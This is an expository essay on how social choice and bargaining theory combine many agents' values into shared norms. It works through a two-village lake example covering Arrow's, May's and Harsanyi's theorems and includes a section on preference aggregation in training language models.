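# Whose values count when agents with unequal bargaining power settle shared norms

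## What it means to combine many agents' values into one norm

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and back with sanctions, which may be a fine or only the neighbours' disapproval. Norms determine who may fish where, who speaks first at a meeting and how much of a harvest goes to people who didn't help bring it in. The agents who live under a norm (people, households, villages, firms, states) usually want different things from it, so some process has to turn their values into a single standard.

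Two bodies of theory deal with how the values of many agents can be combined into one norm. Social choice theory began with the French mathematicians Borda and Condorcet in the eighteenth century and took its modern form from the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1951. It studies rules that turn what each member of a group wants into a collective decision. Bargaining theory, which the mathematician John Nash formulated axiomatically in 1950, studies what parties agree to when each is free to refuse. The same people with the same wants can end up with quite different norms depending on which process they use.

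### Two villages and a lake

Suppose village A has 300 people, village B has 700, and they share a lake. The lake yields a catch worth 100 each season if both villages follow the same norm for dividing it. Without a norm, they foul each other's nets and the lake yields nothing. A also has a pond worth 40 a season, but its people can't work the pond and the lake at once. B has no pond. A party's *fallback* is what it gets if there is no agreement, so A's fallback is 40 and B's is 0.

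Suppose that villagers care only about their own catch, that each village divides its share equally among its people, and that each unit of catch is worth the same to a village however much it already has. An equal amount for every person would give A 30 and B 70. This has an obvious appeal, but it leaves A's people worse off than if they had never come to the meeting. Giving each village half would give A more than its fallback, but each person in A would then get more than twice as much as each person in B. Dividing the catch by population therefore favours B, while taking the fallback into account favours A.

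### Rankings, rules and weights

A group's *alternatives* are the options it has to choose among. Say the villages have narrowed theirs to three divisions: equal shares per head (30 for A, 70 for B), half each, and 60 for A with 40 for B. Everyone in A ranks the 60–40 division first, half each second and equal shares per head last, and everyone in B ranks them in the reverse order. Theorists normally require a ranking to be complete, meaning that it covers every pair of alternatives, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The list of all thousand rankings is a *profile*. An *aggregation rule* is a function that takes a profile and returns one collective ranking or choice.

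"Function" has its mathematical sense here. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out, the rule is the whole table of inputs and outputs, so two sets of instructions that always produce the same outputs from the same inputs count as one rule. If n people each vote for one of two alternatives, there are 2ⁿ profiles, and each can lead to a win for either alternative or to a tie. That makes 3 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules, which is 81 for two people and 6,561 for three. Most of them are absurd (one makes the less popular alternative win), so theorists narrow them down by setting conditions that a reasonable rule should meet.

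The *Pareto condition* requires that whatever everyone prefers is collectively preferred. On the lake, it rules out a norm that leaves a tenth of the catch to rot on the shore, since some other norm would give every villager more. It can't rank the three divisions, because any move from one to another takes fish from one village and gives them to the other. Most changes in public policy also hurt somebody, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* describes how economists who relied on the Pareto principle alone couldn't rank most of them.

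*Anonymity* is the condition that swapping two agents' rankings leaves the collective result unchanged. The result may depend on how many agents hold a given ranking, but not on which agents they are. Majority rule meets this condition, while dictatorship, where the result always copies one agent's ranking, and majority rules that give agents unequal weights violate it.

A *weight* is the number by which a rule multiplies an agent's vote or utility before combining it with the others. For a choice between two alternatives, write +1 for a vote for the first and −1 for a vote for the second. A weighted majority rule computes

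w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

where v stands for each person's vote and w for her weight, and the sign of the total decides. Let the villages vote on half each (+1) against equal shares per head (−1), with a weight of 1 for everyone. The total is 300 − 700 = −400, and equal shares win. Raise the weight of each person in A to 7/3 and the total is zero, a tie. Anything above 7/3 hands the decision to A. Dictatorship is the case where one person has a weight of 1 and everyone else has 0.

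### Utility, and comparing it between people

A ranking records the order in which someone places the alternatives, but not how far apart they are. *Utility* is a number that stands for how good an alternative is for an agent, by whatever standard one has chosen. Utility is *ordinal* if only the order of the numbers carries information, so scores of 3, 2, 1 mean the same as scores of 100, 2, 1. It is *cardinal* if the relative sizes of the differences also carry information, so it is meaningful to say that a fisher gains twice as much from one change as from another. A cardinal scale still has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, like the Celsius scale. Replacing each of an agent's utilities u with a·u + b, for any positive a, therefore preserves all the information in them.

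The arbitrary unit becomes a problem when we add two people's utilities. Suppose a change in the norm raises a fisher in A by 4 on her scale and lowers a fisher in B by 3 on his. The sum is +1, so the change counts as an improvement. Now multiply all his numbers by ten, which is legitimate if his scale isn't tied to hers. The same change costs him 30 and the sum becomes −26, though neither fisher feels any different. A meaningful sum requires a fixed rate of exchange between her units and his. Saying that she is worse off than he is requires a different assumption, that levels on the two scales are comparable. Neither assumption follows from each person's own utility being cardinal.

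For several decades, most economists thought that nobody could justify assuming that one person's gains can be compared with another's. "Every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938. Amartya Sen did the most to reverse this view. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) points out that few people have trouble accepting that the emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. That judgement doesn't require exact measurement, and a rough comparison is enough for many decisions. Sen also warns that measuring contentment would miss how badly off people in lasting deprivation are, because they often adjust their desires to what they can get. One can instead compare incomes, or what people are actually able to do and be. The division of 30 to 70, for example, counts as "equal" only because villagers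 are compared by the catch they receive.

A lot depends on whether one allows comparisons of well-being between people. Arrow's theorem assumes there are none, and shows that no rule for three or more alternatives can then meet a short list of mild-looking conditions. Sen reports that replacing ordinal with cardinal utility doesn't avoid this result, but allowing even ordinal comparisons between people does. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, call richer information of this sort the most promising way out. A plainer reason to want such information is that, as the press release for Sen's Nobel Prize noted, nothing worthwhile can be said about inequality using only each person's ranking. How to divide a lake between two villages is largely a question about inequality.

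### Interests, votes and moral views

So far "what each agent wants" has covered the agent's interests, vote and moral view, which can rank the same norms differently. Equal shares per head would serve the interests of a fisher in B better than half for each village. She might still vote for half each because she expects A to walk out otherwise. If asked what the norm ought to be, she might say that the larger share should go to whichever village has more sick people to feed. That answer drops the assumption that villagers care only about their own catch, which real people often violate. A profile could contain any of these three rankings.

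According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Arrow's book left some doubt about whether his theorem, in economic settings, applied best to people's tastes about their own consumption or to their ethical values about how everyone should fare. Gilardone and Baujard (2013), in *Individual judgments and social choice in Sen's idea of justice and democracy*, recall that Sen warned as early as 1977 against using one framework for every kind of aggregation, and that he thought Arrow's framework was poorly suited to combining interests.

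Sen's Nobel lecture concludes that voting suits elections and committees but is the wrong way to judge how well off a society is, and it gives three reasons. A count of votes leaves out people who don't vote, though they still have interests. Votes also carry no direct information about whose gain is larger. And when everyone simply wants a bigger share, majority voting tends to be thoroughly inconsistent. For example, if three fishers divide a catch of 100 by majority vote, a split of 50, 50 and 0 loses to 60, 0 and 40, which the first and third fishers prefer. The second and third fishers then prefer 0, 40 and 60, but the first and second prefer the original split to that. The two villages avoid this cycle only because B's 700 people vote as a block, which they might not do for long once somebody in B proposes to cut out half the others.

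Gilardone and Baujard argue that, on Sen's account, a person's judgments about justice depend on the position from which they make them, and change with new information and with sympathy for others. Someone from B who spends a winter in A may come home with a different opinion about the pond. Standard aggregation theory takes each ranking as given, which is a reasonable way to model a ballot but fits less well with a norm, because people discuss norms and their enforcement depends partly on whether people think them right.

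### Standing, measurement and combination

Anyone who sets up a process for combining values must make three decisions, which Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum is writing about the proposal to have machines act on society's combined ethical views, but he notes that the same decisions come up wherever people try to combine values, and they come up on the lake too.

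An agent has *standing* if its values are included in the aggregation. The villages have to decide whether standing extends to children and to people not yet born, who may inherit an empty lake. This decision can settle the outcome before anyone votes. If only boat owners had standing, and village A had 200 boats to village B's 100, A would have the majority.

Measurement is the procedure for finding out the values of those who have standing. In a fishing community, one could hold a ballot, watch where people set their nets, or estimate how much food each household needs. These methods can give different results, since what a fisher says in front of his neighbours won't always match how he fishes.

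Different ways of combining the same values can yield different norms. Suppose we measure utility by the catch in the same three divisions. A majority vote of all villagers picks equal shares per head. A rule that maximizes whichever village's share is smaller picks half each. Adding up the two villages' utilities does not favor any division, because every division totals 100.

Baum argues that the villages can't leave these decisions to the process itself. A group can vote on who gets a vote, but somebody has to hold that vote, with some list of voters and some way of counting. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Whoever sets up the process makes the first choice about whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, and all later decisions depend on that choice.

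### Rules and negotiations

A decision rule fixes each agent's influence in advance. If all thousand villagers have one vote each, A's pond doesn't affect how much an A villager's vote counts. In a negotiation, nobody assigns these weights. Each village has a *veto*, meaning it can block any agreement but can't impose one. The villages are equal in this respect, but a refusal leaves A with a pond worth 40 and B with nothing. *Bargaining power* is whatever lets a party obtain a larger share of an agreement, and a better fallback is one source of it. Others are a credible threat, patience, and rights that the procedure gives to one side.

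Nash's model describes the situation by the set of feasible outcomes, each given as the parties' utilities, and the list of their fallbacks, which bargaining theory calls the *disagreement point*. For the villages, with utility equal to the value of the catch, the feasible set contains every pair (a, b) of non-negative numbers with a + b ≤ 100, and the disagreement point is (40, 0). Neither village has reason to accept less than its fallback, which rules out every agreement with a below 40, including equal shares per head, and leaves a gain of 60 for the two to divide. A *solution* is a formula that picks one outcome for every such problem. Nash's solution picks the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks, and other solutions use different formulas.

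The model leaves out a lot. It treats each village as one party, so the figures 300 and 700 don't appear in it. It also omits the pond's history, so the pair (40, 0) is the same whether A's grandparents dug the pond or took it from B's grandparents.

Real groups mix bargaining and voting. The villages might negotiate over which voting rule to adopt. A vote for equal shares settles the matter only if A has to abide by it. If A can go back to its pond, the vote is only an offer that A will turn down. B could try to enforce the vote with sanctions, such as shunning anyone from A who defies it, but the threat of sanctions is a form of bargaining power.

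There are four main views on what the lake's norm should depend on. The first is that every villager's values should get equal weight, whichever village she lives in and whatever she could get elsewhere. The second is that like-minded groups should get a share of the outcome that matches their share of the population, so A's 300 people should not lose everything to B's 700 just because they are fewer. The third is that a norm may reflect bargaining power, and that A may ask for more because it has a pond, since nobody has reason to keep an agreement that leaves them worse off than having none. The fourth is that a fair norm must exclude such power, because having a pond to go back to doesn't make anyone deserve more of the lake.

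## The view that every agent counts equally

John Stuart Mill credited Jeremy Bentham with the dictum "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". In the lake example, this would give a villager in A the same influence over the norm as a villager in B, regardless of how much either could catch elsewhere. The view does not settle whether animals or people not yet born should be included among the agents.

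The case for counting every agent equally rests largely on how hard it is to justify anything else. Everyone on the list will have to live under the norm, so anyone who wants one villager to count for more than another owes the rest a reason. A larger stake doesn't justify extra weight under a rule that adds up utilities, because the rule already registers it as a larger difference in utility and the weight would count it twice. Better knowledge is a good reason when the agents are estimating a fact, such as how many trout the lake holds, but Adler (2016) explains in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* why it may not carry over to morality. He examines the theory that moral facts consist in what a community of idealised advisors would prefer. On that theory the advisors can't all be wrong together, so none of them has special expertise and each gets the same weight. If their preferences were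 only evidence about some independent moral truth, the better judges among them might deserve more. As for bargaining power, A's pond may explain why B gives way in a negotiation, but it doesn't make a fish from the lake more nourishing to somebody in A.

An equal count can apply to people's votes or to their interests. The best-known result about votes concerns a choice between two alternatives.

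### Majority rule between two alternatives

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that satisfies four conditions. *Universal domain* requires the rule to give a result for every possible combination of votes. *Anonymity* requires the result to stay the same when two voters swap votes. *Neutrality* requires equal treatment of the alternatives, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. *Positive responsiveness* requires that if some voters move towards an alternative that was tied or winning, and nobody moves away from it, that alternative wins.

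The lake example shows why. Suppose 700 villagers vote for equal shares per head and 300 for half each, and some rule fails to pick equal shares. If everyone switches sides, neutrality requires that equal shares win or tie with only 300 votes. If 400 people then move over to equal shares, positive responsiveness requires that it win. The count is now 700 to 300 again, and by anonymity it doesn't matter which 700, so the rule must also pick equal shares in the original vote, which contradicts the supposition.

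Other familiar rules each break one of the conditions. Requiring two thirds of the votes to change an existing norm breaks neutrality, because it favours the status quo. Requiring two thirds for either side, with a tie otherwise, breaks positive responsiveness, because one extra vote often doesn't break a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a bias towards one alternative is sometimes justified, as when a jury presumes innocence. May's theorem therefore supports majority rule only for those who already accept the conditions, and defenders of unequal weights reject one of them, anonymity.

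Majority rule can also be defended on utilitarian grounds. If each person is equally likely to favour either alternative, and everyone gains the same amount from getting her way, majority rule maximises each person's expected utility. Neither assumption holds on the lake. Someone in A knows in advance that she'll lose every vote on how to divide the catch. The stakes also differ, since moving from equal shares to half each gives every person in A an extra 20/300 of a unit, or about 0.067, and takes 20/700, or about 0.029, from every person in B. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes vary, the rule that maximises total utility weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. Here the ratio of stakes is 7/3, and giving each vote from A that weight produces a tie. So if we measure utility by the catch, majority rule selects equal shares even though weighing everyone's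 interests equally gives no reason to prefer either norm.

Condorcet gave a different defence of majority rule, for questions that have a correct answer. Suppose the villagers are voting on whether finer nets would empty the lake, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. A majority vote among three villagers is right about 65% of the time, and among 101 villagers about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, larger groups do worse. The benefit of larger groups also depends on independent judgment, so if everyone in B repeats what one respected boat-builder thinks, B's 700 votes reflect only one person's judgment.

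### Arrow's theorem

With three or more alternatives, majority voting can run into a cycle like the one over the catch, even when nobody is after a bigger share. Suppose three fishers have to decide whether to close the lake in spring, summer or autumn:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher 1 | spring | summer | autumn |
| Fisher 2 | summer | autumn | spring |
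| Fisher 3 | autumn | spring | summer |

Two of the three prefer spring to summer, two prefer summer to autumn, and two prefer autumn to spring. Whichever season they choose, a majority would prefer a different one.

Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. His theorem covers groups of at least two agents with at least three alternatives, and it says that no aggregation rule meets all of the following conditions:

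- *Universal domain*: the rule accepts every possible profile of complete and transitive rankings.
- *Ordering*: the collective ranking is itself complete and transitive.
- *Pareto condition*: as before, unanimous preferences prevail.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each agent ranks x and y.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no agent whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.

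The proof shrinks the group that can settle the collective ranking until one agent is left. Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except ordering, as the closed-seasons example shows.

The political scientist William Riker went too far when he took Arrow's theorem to show that populist democracy is impossible. The theorem is also a poor argument against equal counting, because its conditions don't include anonymity. They rule out a dictator but allow other unequal weights, so using such weights doesn't avoid the problem. If the three fishers have votes worth 2, 2 and 3, for example, any two of them still outvote the third, and the same cycle appears.

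A group can keep an equal count by giving up one of the other conditions. It can give up universal domain if its members' rankings happen to be orderly enough. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority cycles can't occur when the alternatives lie along a line and everyone has a favourite point, liking the others less the further away they are on either side. The three divisions of the catch fit this pattern when ordered by A's share, because everyone in A has her favourite at one end and everyone in B has his at the other. It is less clear how often real disagreements have this form. If all rankings were equally likely, cycles would be probable in large electorates, but small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports polls taken before and after group discussion whose results are consistent with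 the idea that talking brings people's rankings into line in this way, though it calls for more work.

The group can also give up independence, as nearly all familiar voting methods do. The *Borda count* gives an alternative points according to its place on each ballot. With three alternatives, first place earns two points, second earns one and third earns none. Suppose three fishers rank spring first, summer second and autumn third, while two others rank summer first, autumn second and spring third. Summer wins with 7 points to spring's 6, although three of the five prefer spring. If the two others then move spring up to second place, spring wins with 8 points, even though nobody has changed their preference between spring and summer. The count treats everyone equally, but it lets people's rankings of autumn decide between spring and summer, which gives them a reason to misreport where they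 rank autumn.

The remaining option is to use richer information about how much people gain or lose, which leads to adding up their utilities. This may not be possible when the values are people's moral views.

### Combining moral views

Adler's advisors are rational, well informed and impartial, and they rank alternatives by moral goodness. The philosopher Michael Smith has argued that fully rational people would converge on the same desires, which would make combining those desires trivial. Adler doubts that they would converge, because on the usual formal conception, being rational means having coherent preferences. One person may coherently and impartially want much higher taxes for the sake of equality because this fits the values she grew up with, while another with a different upbringing may not.

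Adler asks what follows if the advisors can disagree in any way. He keeps universal domain, anonymity and independence, together with two Pareto conditions: if every advisor strictly prefers x to y, x is morally better, and if every advisor thinks x is at least as good as y, then x is morally at least as good. Unlike Arrow, he allows rankings in which two alternatives are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. With more than two alternatives, exactly one rule meets his conditions. Under this *Unanimity Rule*, x is at least as good as y if and only if every advisor thinks so. If one advisor strictly prefers x and another strictly prefers y, the two alternatives are therefore incomparable.

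If the thousand villagers were such advisors, one who sincerely thought the 60–40 division fairer than equal shares would leave the two incomparable, even if the other 999 disagreed. Counting everyone equally thus leads to a rule that gives no answer to most questions people argue about.

One can resist this by denying that every disagreement is possible. If three options differ only in how many babies somebody tortures, no advisor is likely to prefer more torture. When the range of possible disagreement is narrow enough, majority voting satisfies the same axioms. But Adler also thinks that the same pattern of preferences should produce the same pattern of results whatever the alternatives are about. If so, and if for every number of alternatives there is some subject on which advisors could disagree without limit, the Unanimity Rule applies to all subjects with more than two alternatives.

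Giving up independence would allow the use of the Borda count. Adler finds this unnatural for moral questions, because whether a policy that makes people happier is better than one that leaves them freer shouldn't depend on whether the government is also considering a health programme. Still, he allows that someone might reasonably drop independence after seeing how few options the Unanimity Rule can rank.

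He is more sceptical about attaching strengths to moral preferences and adding them up. People say that curing a headache would do more for Ron than a new television would, but nobody says that giving to Oxfam would bring Ron more "moral satisfaction" than giving to Greenpeace. This is a fair point about satisfaction but perhaps not about strength, because people do call one wrong far worse than another, which is a judgment of degree as well as order.

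### Harsanyi's theorem

For interests, the case for adding up utilities is much stronger, and the economist John Harsanyi gave it its best-known form in 1955. His theorem concerns choices under risk. An *expected-utility agent* values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If equal shares are worth 10 to a fisher and half each is worth 20, a coin toss between them is worth 15. Harsanyi assumed that every agent ranks gambles in this way, and that the collective ranking does so too. He added a Pareto condition: if every agent is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. It follows that the collective ranking has the form

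W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Here u stands for each agent's utility and w for her weight. If the group must also prefer one gamble to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody objects, we can take all the weights to be positive.

The Pareto condition requires two gambles that give every agent the same expected utility to have the same collective value, so collective value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between two gambles, each agent's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities for the two. Collective value must also be halfway between its values for the two, because the group ranks gambles by expected utility as well. The same holds, in proportion, for a coin with any bias, so collective value must be a weighted sum of the individual expected utilities, plus a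 constant. The agents' attitudes to risk make their utilities cardinal.

The assumption about the collective ranking is the easiest to attack. Suppose two fishers want the only fishing licence equally. With equal weights and a common scale, giving it to the first fisher has the same collective value as tossing a coin for it. Many people think the coin toss is fairer, as the economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967. A group that agrees isn't ranking gambles by the expected value of the final outcomes.

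A bigger problem for the equal-counting view is that the theorem doesn't require equal weights. A weighted sum in which one villager counts a hundred times as much as any other satisfies every assumption. Each person's unit of utility is also arbitrary, so giving everybody a weight of 1 has no clear meaning until someone fixes the scales. Finally, the theorem deals with one preference profile at a time, so it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when people's preferences change.

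Requiring more consistency doesn't produce equality either. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, study rules that give a collective preference for every subgroup as well as for the whole. They require that if one group prefers x to y, and a separate group either agrees or is indifferent, the two together prefer x to y. Given enough variety in the preferences and a common reference point for the scales, the result is a weighted average in which each member keeps the same positive weight in every group she belongs to. The ratio between two members' weights is then fixed, but it can be any positive number. If the requirement doesn't cover indifference, the rule may even sort the members into ranks and ignore everyone below the highest rank present.

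So equality has to be added as a further moral premise. Harsanyi added it in a separate argument, in which someone chooses a norm as if she had an equal chance of being any member of the group. If she maximises her expected utility, she picks the norm with the highest average utility. The equal chances make everyone count the same, but she still has to compare being a fisher in A with being one in B. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik (2025) reach a similar conclusion about machines in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, where they argue that combining many people's values doesn't remove the need for moral commitments but "merely relocates it".

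### Putting utilities on a common scale

If nobody can compare people's well-being directly, one might still give each person's utilities the same spread, for example by setting everyone's worst alternative at 0 and best at 1. If villagers care only about their own catch, the divisions 30–70, 50–50 and 60–40 then have utilities of 0, 2/3 and 1 for someone in A, and 1, 1/3 and 0 for someone in B. Adding up over all thousand villagers gives 700 for 30–70 (equal shares per head), about 433 for 50–50 and 300 for 60–40, so B's favourite wins easily. Someone in A has more than twice as much fish at stake, but the scaling removes this difference, so the larger village prevails much as it does in a vote.

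The outcome also depends on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose the list also includes closing the lake, which would leave A with its pond and B with nothing. This is the worst outcome for B's people, so it stretches their scale from a range of 30 to 70, while A's range doesn't change. The three divisions now tie at 700 each because of an option that nobody ranks first. In effect, listing "no agreement" as an alternative has let A's pond influence an equal count.

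Another method equalises the *variance*, the average squared distance of a person's utilities from their mean. In an example with ten possible norms, one fisher wants a particular norm and is indifferent among the other nine. Another likes five of them equally and dislikes the other five equally. On the 0-to-1 scale, both have a gap of 1 between what they like and what they don't. But of the 45 pairs of norms, the first fisher has a preference in 9 and the second in 25. Setting both variances to 1 compensates for this by widening the first fisher's gap to about 3.3 and the second's to 2, which makes the sum of squared gaps over all pairs the same for both.

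Compared with the 0-to-1 scale, equal variance favours people who have one overriding hope or fear. Like that scale, it depends on which norms are listed, since entering the same norm in ten slightly different versions changes everyone's variance. Both methods are reasonable ways to give people an equal say when nobody knows how much they gain or lose, but they don't give people's well-being equal weight, because they would assign the same spread to a family facing hunger and a weekend angler.

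Amartya Sen and, in more detail, John Weymark raised a separate objection, which would stand even if everyone agreed on the scales. Harsanyi regarded his weighted sum as a defence of utilitarianism, the doctrine that one should maximise total well-being. But the utilities in his theorem are numbers that reproduce people's choices among gambles, and nothing in the theorem shows that they also measure well-being.

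Suppose that two fishers' well-being can be measured, and that both are cautious, so that the numbers describing their choices are the square roots of their well-being. One norm gives the first fisher 100 and the second 0, and another gives each of them 36. Total well-being is higher under the first norm (100 against 72), but Harsanyi's sum, which adds the square roots, is higher under the second (12 against 10). A group that follows the theorem with equal weights would therefore choose the second norm, which a utilitarian would reject. Some defenders, including the philosopher John Broome, reply that choices under risk may be the best way we have to understand what amounts of well-being are. This reply has some force, but it is a claim about the nature of well-being, and one can accept all of Harsanyi's axioms without accepting it.

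### What an equal count does on the lake

Now suppose the villages can choose any division of the 100, with a for A and b for B. If each person has one vote and the majority decides, B gets everything, because B's 700 people can always vote for a division that gives them more, until A has nothing.

The sum of everyone's catch is 100 for every division, as before, so counting interests equally ranks every division the same, even one that gives all the fish to one village. Scaling each person's utilities from 0 to 1 would break the tie, but it would give the same result as the vote, because the total becomes 3a + 7b, which is highest when B takes everything.

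The usual way to get a more even result is to assume that a fish is worth more to someone who has few. If utility is the logarithm of a person's catch, doubling the catch is worth the same to everyone, however much she starts with. The total is then

300 ln(a/300) + 700 ln(b/700).

At the maximum, moving a little fish from one village to the other makes no difference, which requires 300/a = 700/b. Since a and b add up to 100, A gets 30 and B gets 70, or a tenth of a unit for each person. Any utility function with diminishing returns, not just the logarithm, leads to equal shares per head if it is the same for everybody. The split does depend on the equal weights. If each person in A counted double, A would get about 46.

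This is probably the most attractive result that the equal-counting view can offer the villages, but reaching it also required deciding that the villagers' utilities are comparable, have the same shape and flatten out. Even with these assumptions, A would do better at its pond.

### Learning one scale from many raters

Developers of language models combine values in this way when they ask many people which of two responses they prefer and fit a single scale of quality to all the answers. They usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which a rater is more likely to pick a response the more its utility exceeds the other's. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, the fitted scale ranks responses by their Borda count, which here means the average share of comparisons that a response wins.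 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that in practice, sparse data and the need to generalise across prompts obscure this rule. A Borda count can miss the response with the highest average utility, and Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how large the shortfall can be. They define *distortion* as the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and what a method delivers. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and β measures how reliably raters pick the response they like better. If each rater makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below D = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)), which is about 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 when β is large. This is because a small minority with an intense preference and a majority with a mild opposite one can together produce answers that look like coin tosses.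 For large β, the Borda count's distortion is at least about β, or twice the minimum. Gölz and colleagues showed that it is at most D², and *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) lowered this limit to 2D, about 5.1 when β is 5. These limits for the Borda count assume that training can move the model any distance from its starting point. Normally, training has to keep the model close to that point, and the standard method's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. A second method, which looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average, still achieves D. Worst cases may be far from typical, though. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from human ratings of four coffees, and found that the second method had an average distortion of only 1.28 even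 for the group it served worst.

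## Which groups a decision rule responds to, and what share they are owed

When the villages divided the catch by majority vote, every vote had the same weight, yet B's 700 people could take everything. To see who can settle a matter, we have to look at groups as well as weights. A group is *decisive* for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else wants. A group is decisive overall if this holds for every pair of alternatives. Under majority rule, any 501 of the thousand villagers form a decisive group, so B contains many such groups and A contains none.

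### How a decisive group shrinks to one person

The usual proof of Arrow's theorem is about decisive groups and has two steps, which *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (2022) calls field expansion and group contraction. Field expansion means that a group that is decisive over one pair of alternatives is decisive over every pair. Group contraction means that any decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

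The fishers who have to close the lake in spring, summer or autumn can also illustrate field expansion. Suppose a group that prefers spring to summer gets its way even when everyone outside it prefers summer. Let its members rank spring first, summer second and autumn third, and let everyone else rank summer first, with spring and autumn below it in either order. The collective ranking puts spring above summer because the group gets its way, and summer above autumn because everyone agrees. By transitivity, spring is above autumn. The outsiders could have ranked spring and autumn either way, and independence means that only people's rankings of those two seasons can affect the result. The group is therefore decisive for spring over autumn. Repeating the argument with the seasons in other roles extends its power to every pair.

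For group contraction, start with everyone. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is a decisive group. Take any decisive group with at least two members, split it into two parts, and suppose people have these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the group | spring | summer | autumn |
| The other part | summer | autumn | spring |
| Everyone else | autumn | spring | summer |

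This is the cycle that defeated majority voting. Both parts of the decisive group prefer summer to autumn, so the collective ranking puts summer above autumn. If it also puts spring above autumn, the part in the top row prevails over everyone else, and by field expansion that part is decisive. Otherwise, the collective ranking puts autumn at least level with spring, and therefore summer above spring. Only the part in the middle row prefers summer to spring, so that part is decisive. Either way there is a smaller decisive group. Repeating the split eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

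Because of independence, a group that gets its way in one contrived profile must get its way in every profile where people rank that pair in the same way. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) describes the result in terms of the collection of all decisive groups, which Arrow's conditions force to be an *ultrafilter*. This means, among other things, that the members common to two decisive groups also form a decisive group. With finitely many people, the only such collections consist of all the groups that include one particular person. The decisive groups under majority rule don't form an ultrafilter, since two groups of 501 villagers may have only two members in common, and those two can't settle anything.

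### Oligarchies and vetoes

One response is to weaken the requirements on the collective ranking. Arrow requires both preference and indifference to be transitive, which is demanding even for individuals. A fisher may not notice the difference between a catch of 30 and one of 31, or between 31 and 32, and still prefer 32 to 30. *Quasi-transitivity* requires only strict preference to be transitive. Piggins (2017), in *Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems*, points out that field expansion needs only quasi-transitivity, while group contraction needs full transitivity. The contraction argument combined "autumn is at least as good as spring" with a strict preference, and under quasi-transitivity that step is invalid if spring and autumn tie.

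Weakening transitivity to quasi-transitivity gains little. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if the collective ranking is complete and quasi-transitive, and the rule meets Arrow's other conditions, there is an *oligarchy*, with dictatorship as the one-member case. An oligarchy is a decisive group in which every member also has a veto, so if any one of them prefers x to y, the collective ranking can't put y above x.

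The reason is that decisive groups still have to overlap. Suppose two groups are each decisive. Let everyone in one prefer spring to summer and everyone in the other prefer summer to autumn, and arrange the rankings so that only the people who belong to both prefer spring to autumn. Spring then beats summer and summer beats autumn, so spring beats autumn, and by field expansion the people in the overlap are decisive. It follows that there is a smallest decisive group, which every other decisive group includes. Now suppose a member of it prefers spring to summer, and summer wins anyway. The people who prefer summer would then have got their way against everyone else and would be a decisive group without her, which is impossible. (This leaves aside people who are indifferent.)

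If the rule also has to satisfy anonymity, the oligarchy must include everybody, so each of the thousand villagers has a veto. The standard example is the *Pareto extension rule*, which ranks one norm above another only if everyone prefers it and otherwise declares a tie. All three divisions of the catch tie under this rule. Adler's Unanimity Rule is similar but treats such pairs as incomparable, so neither rule helps choose among the three divisions.

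A still weaker requirement is *acyclicity*, which only forbids loops of strict preference like the one over the closed seasons. This ensures that any finite list has at least one alternative that no other beats. Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 1972 that, if positive responsiveness is added to Arrow's other conditions, somebody still has a veto, except in very small groups.

Without positive responsiveness, more rules are possible, including supermajority rules. Suppose one division ranks above another only if more than two thirds of the villagers prefer it, and otherwise the two tie. With three divisions, no loop can occur. Fewer than a third of the villagers would disagree with each link in the loop, so at least one villager would agree with all three links, and her own ranking would be a cycle, which is impossible. With m alternatives, the same argument requires a majority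 of more than (m − 1)/m. The villages therefore need 667 of their 1,000 votes for three divisions, which B can supply alone. For four divisions they need 751, so A's 300 people have a joint veto. For a thousand divisions they need all 1,000 votes, so every villager has a veto.

Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that this pattern is general. When there are more alternatives than people, every acyclic rule that meets Arrow's other conditions lets somebody veto at least a certain number of pairs of alternatives. As the number of alternatives grows without limit, the fraction of pairs that some individual can veto approaches one. A catch can be divided in any number of ways, so the result applies to the villages unless somebody shortens the list of options. Vetoes can do harm because a person whose consent is necessary can hold out for a better deal.

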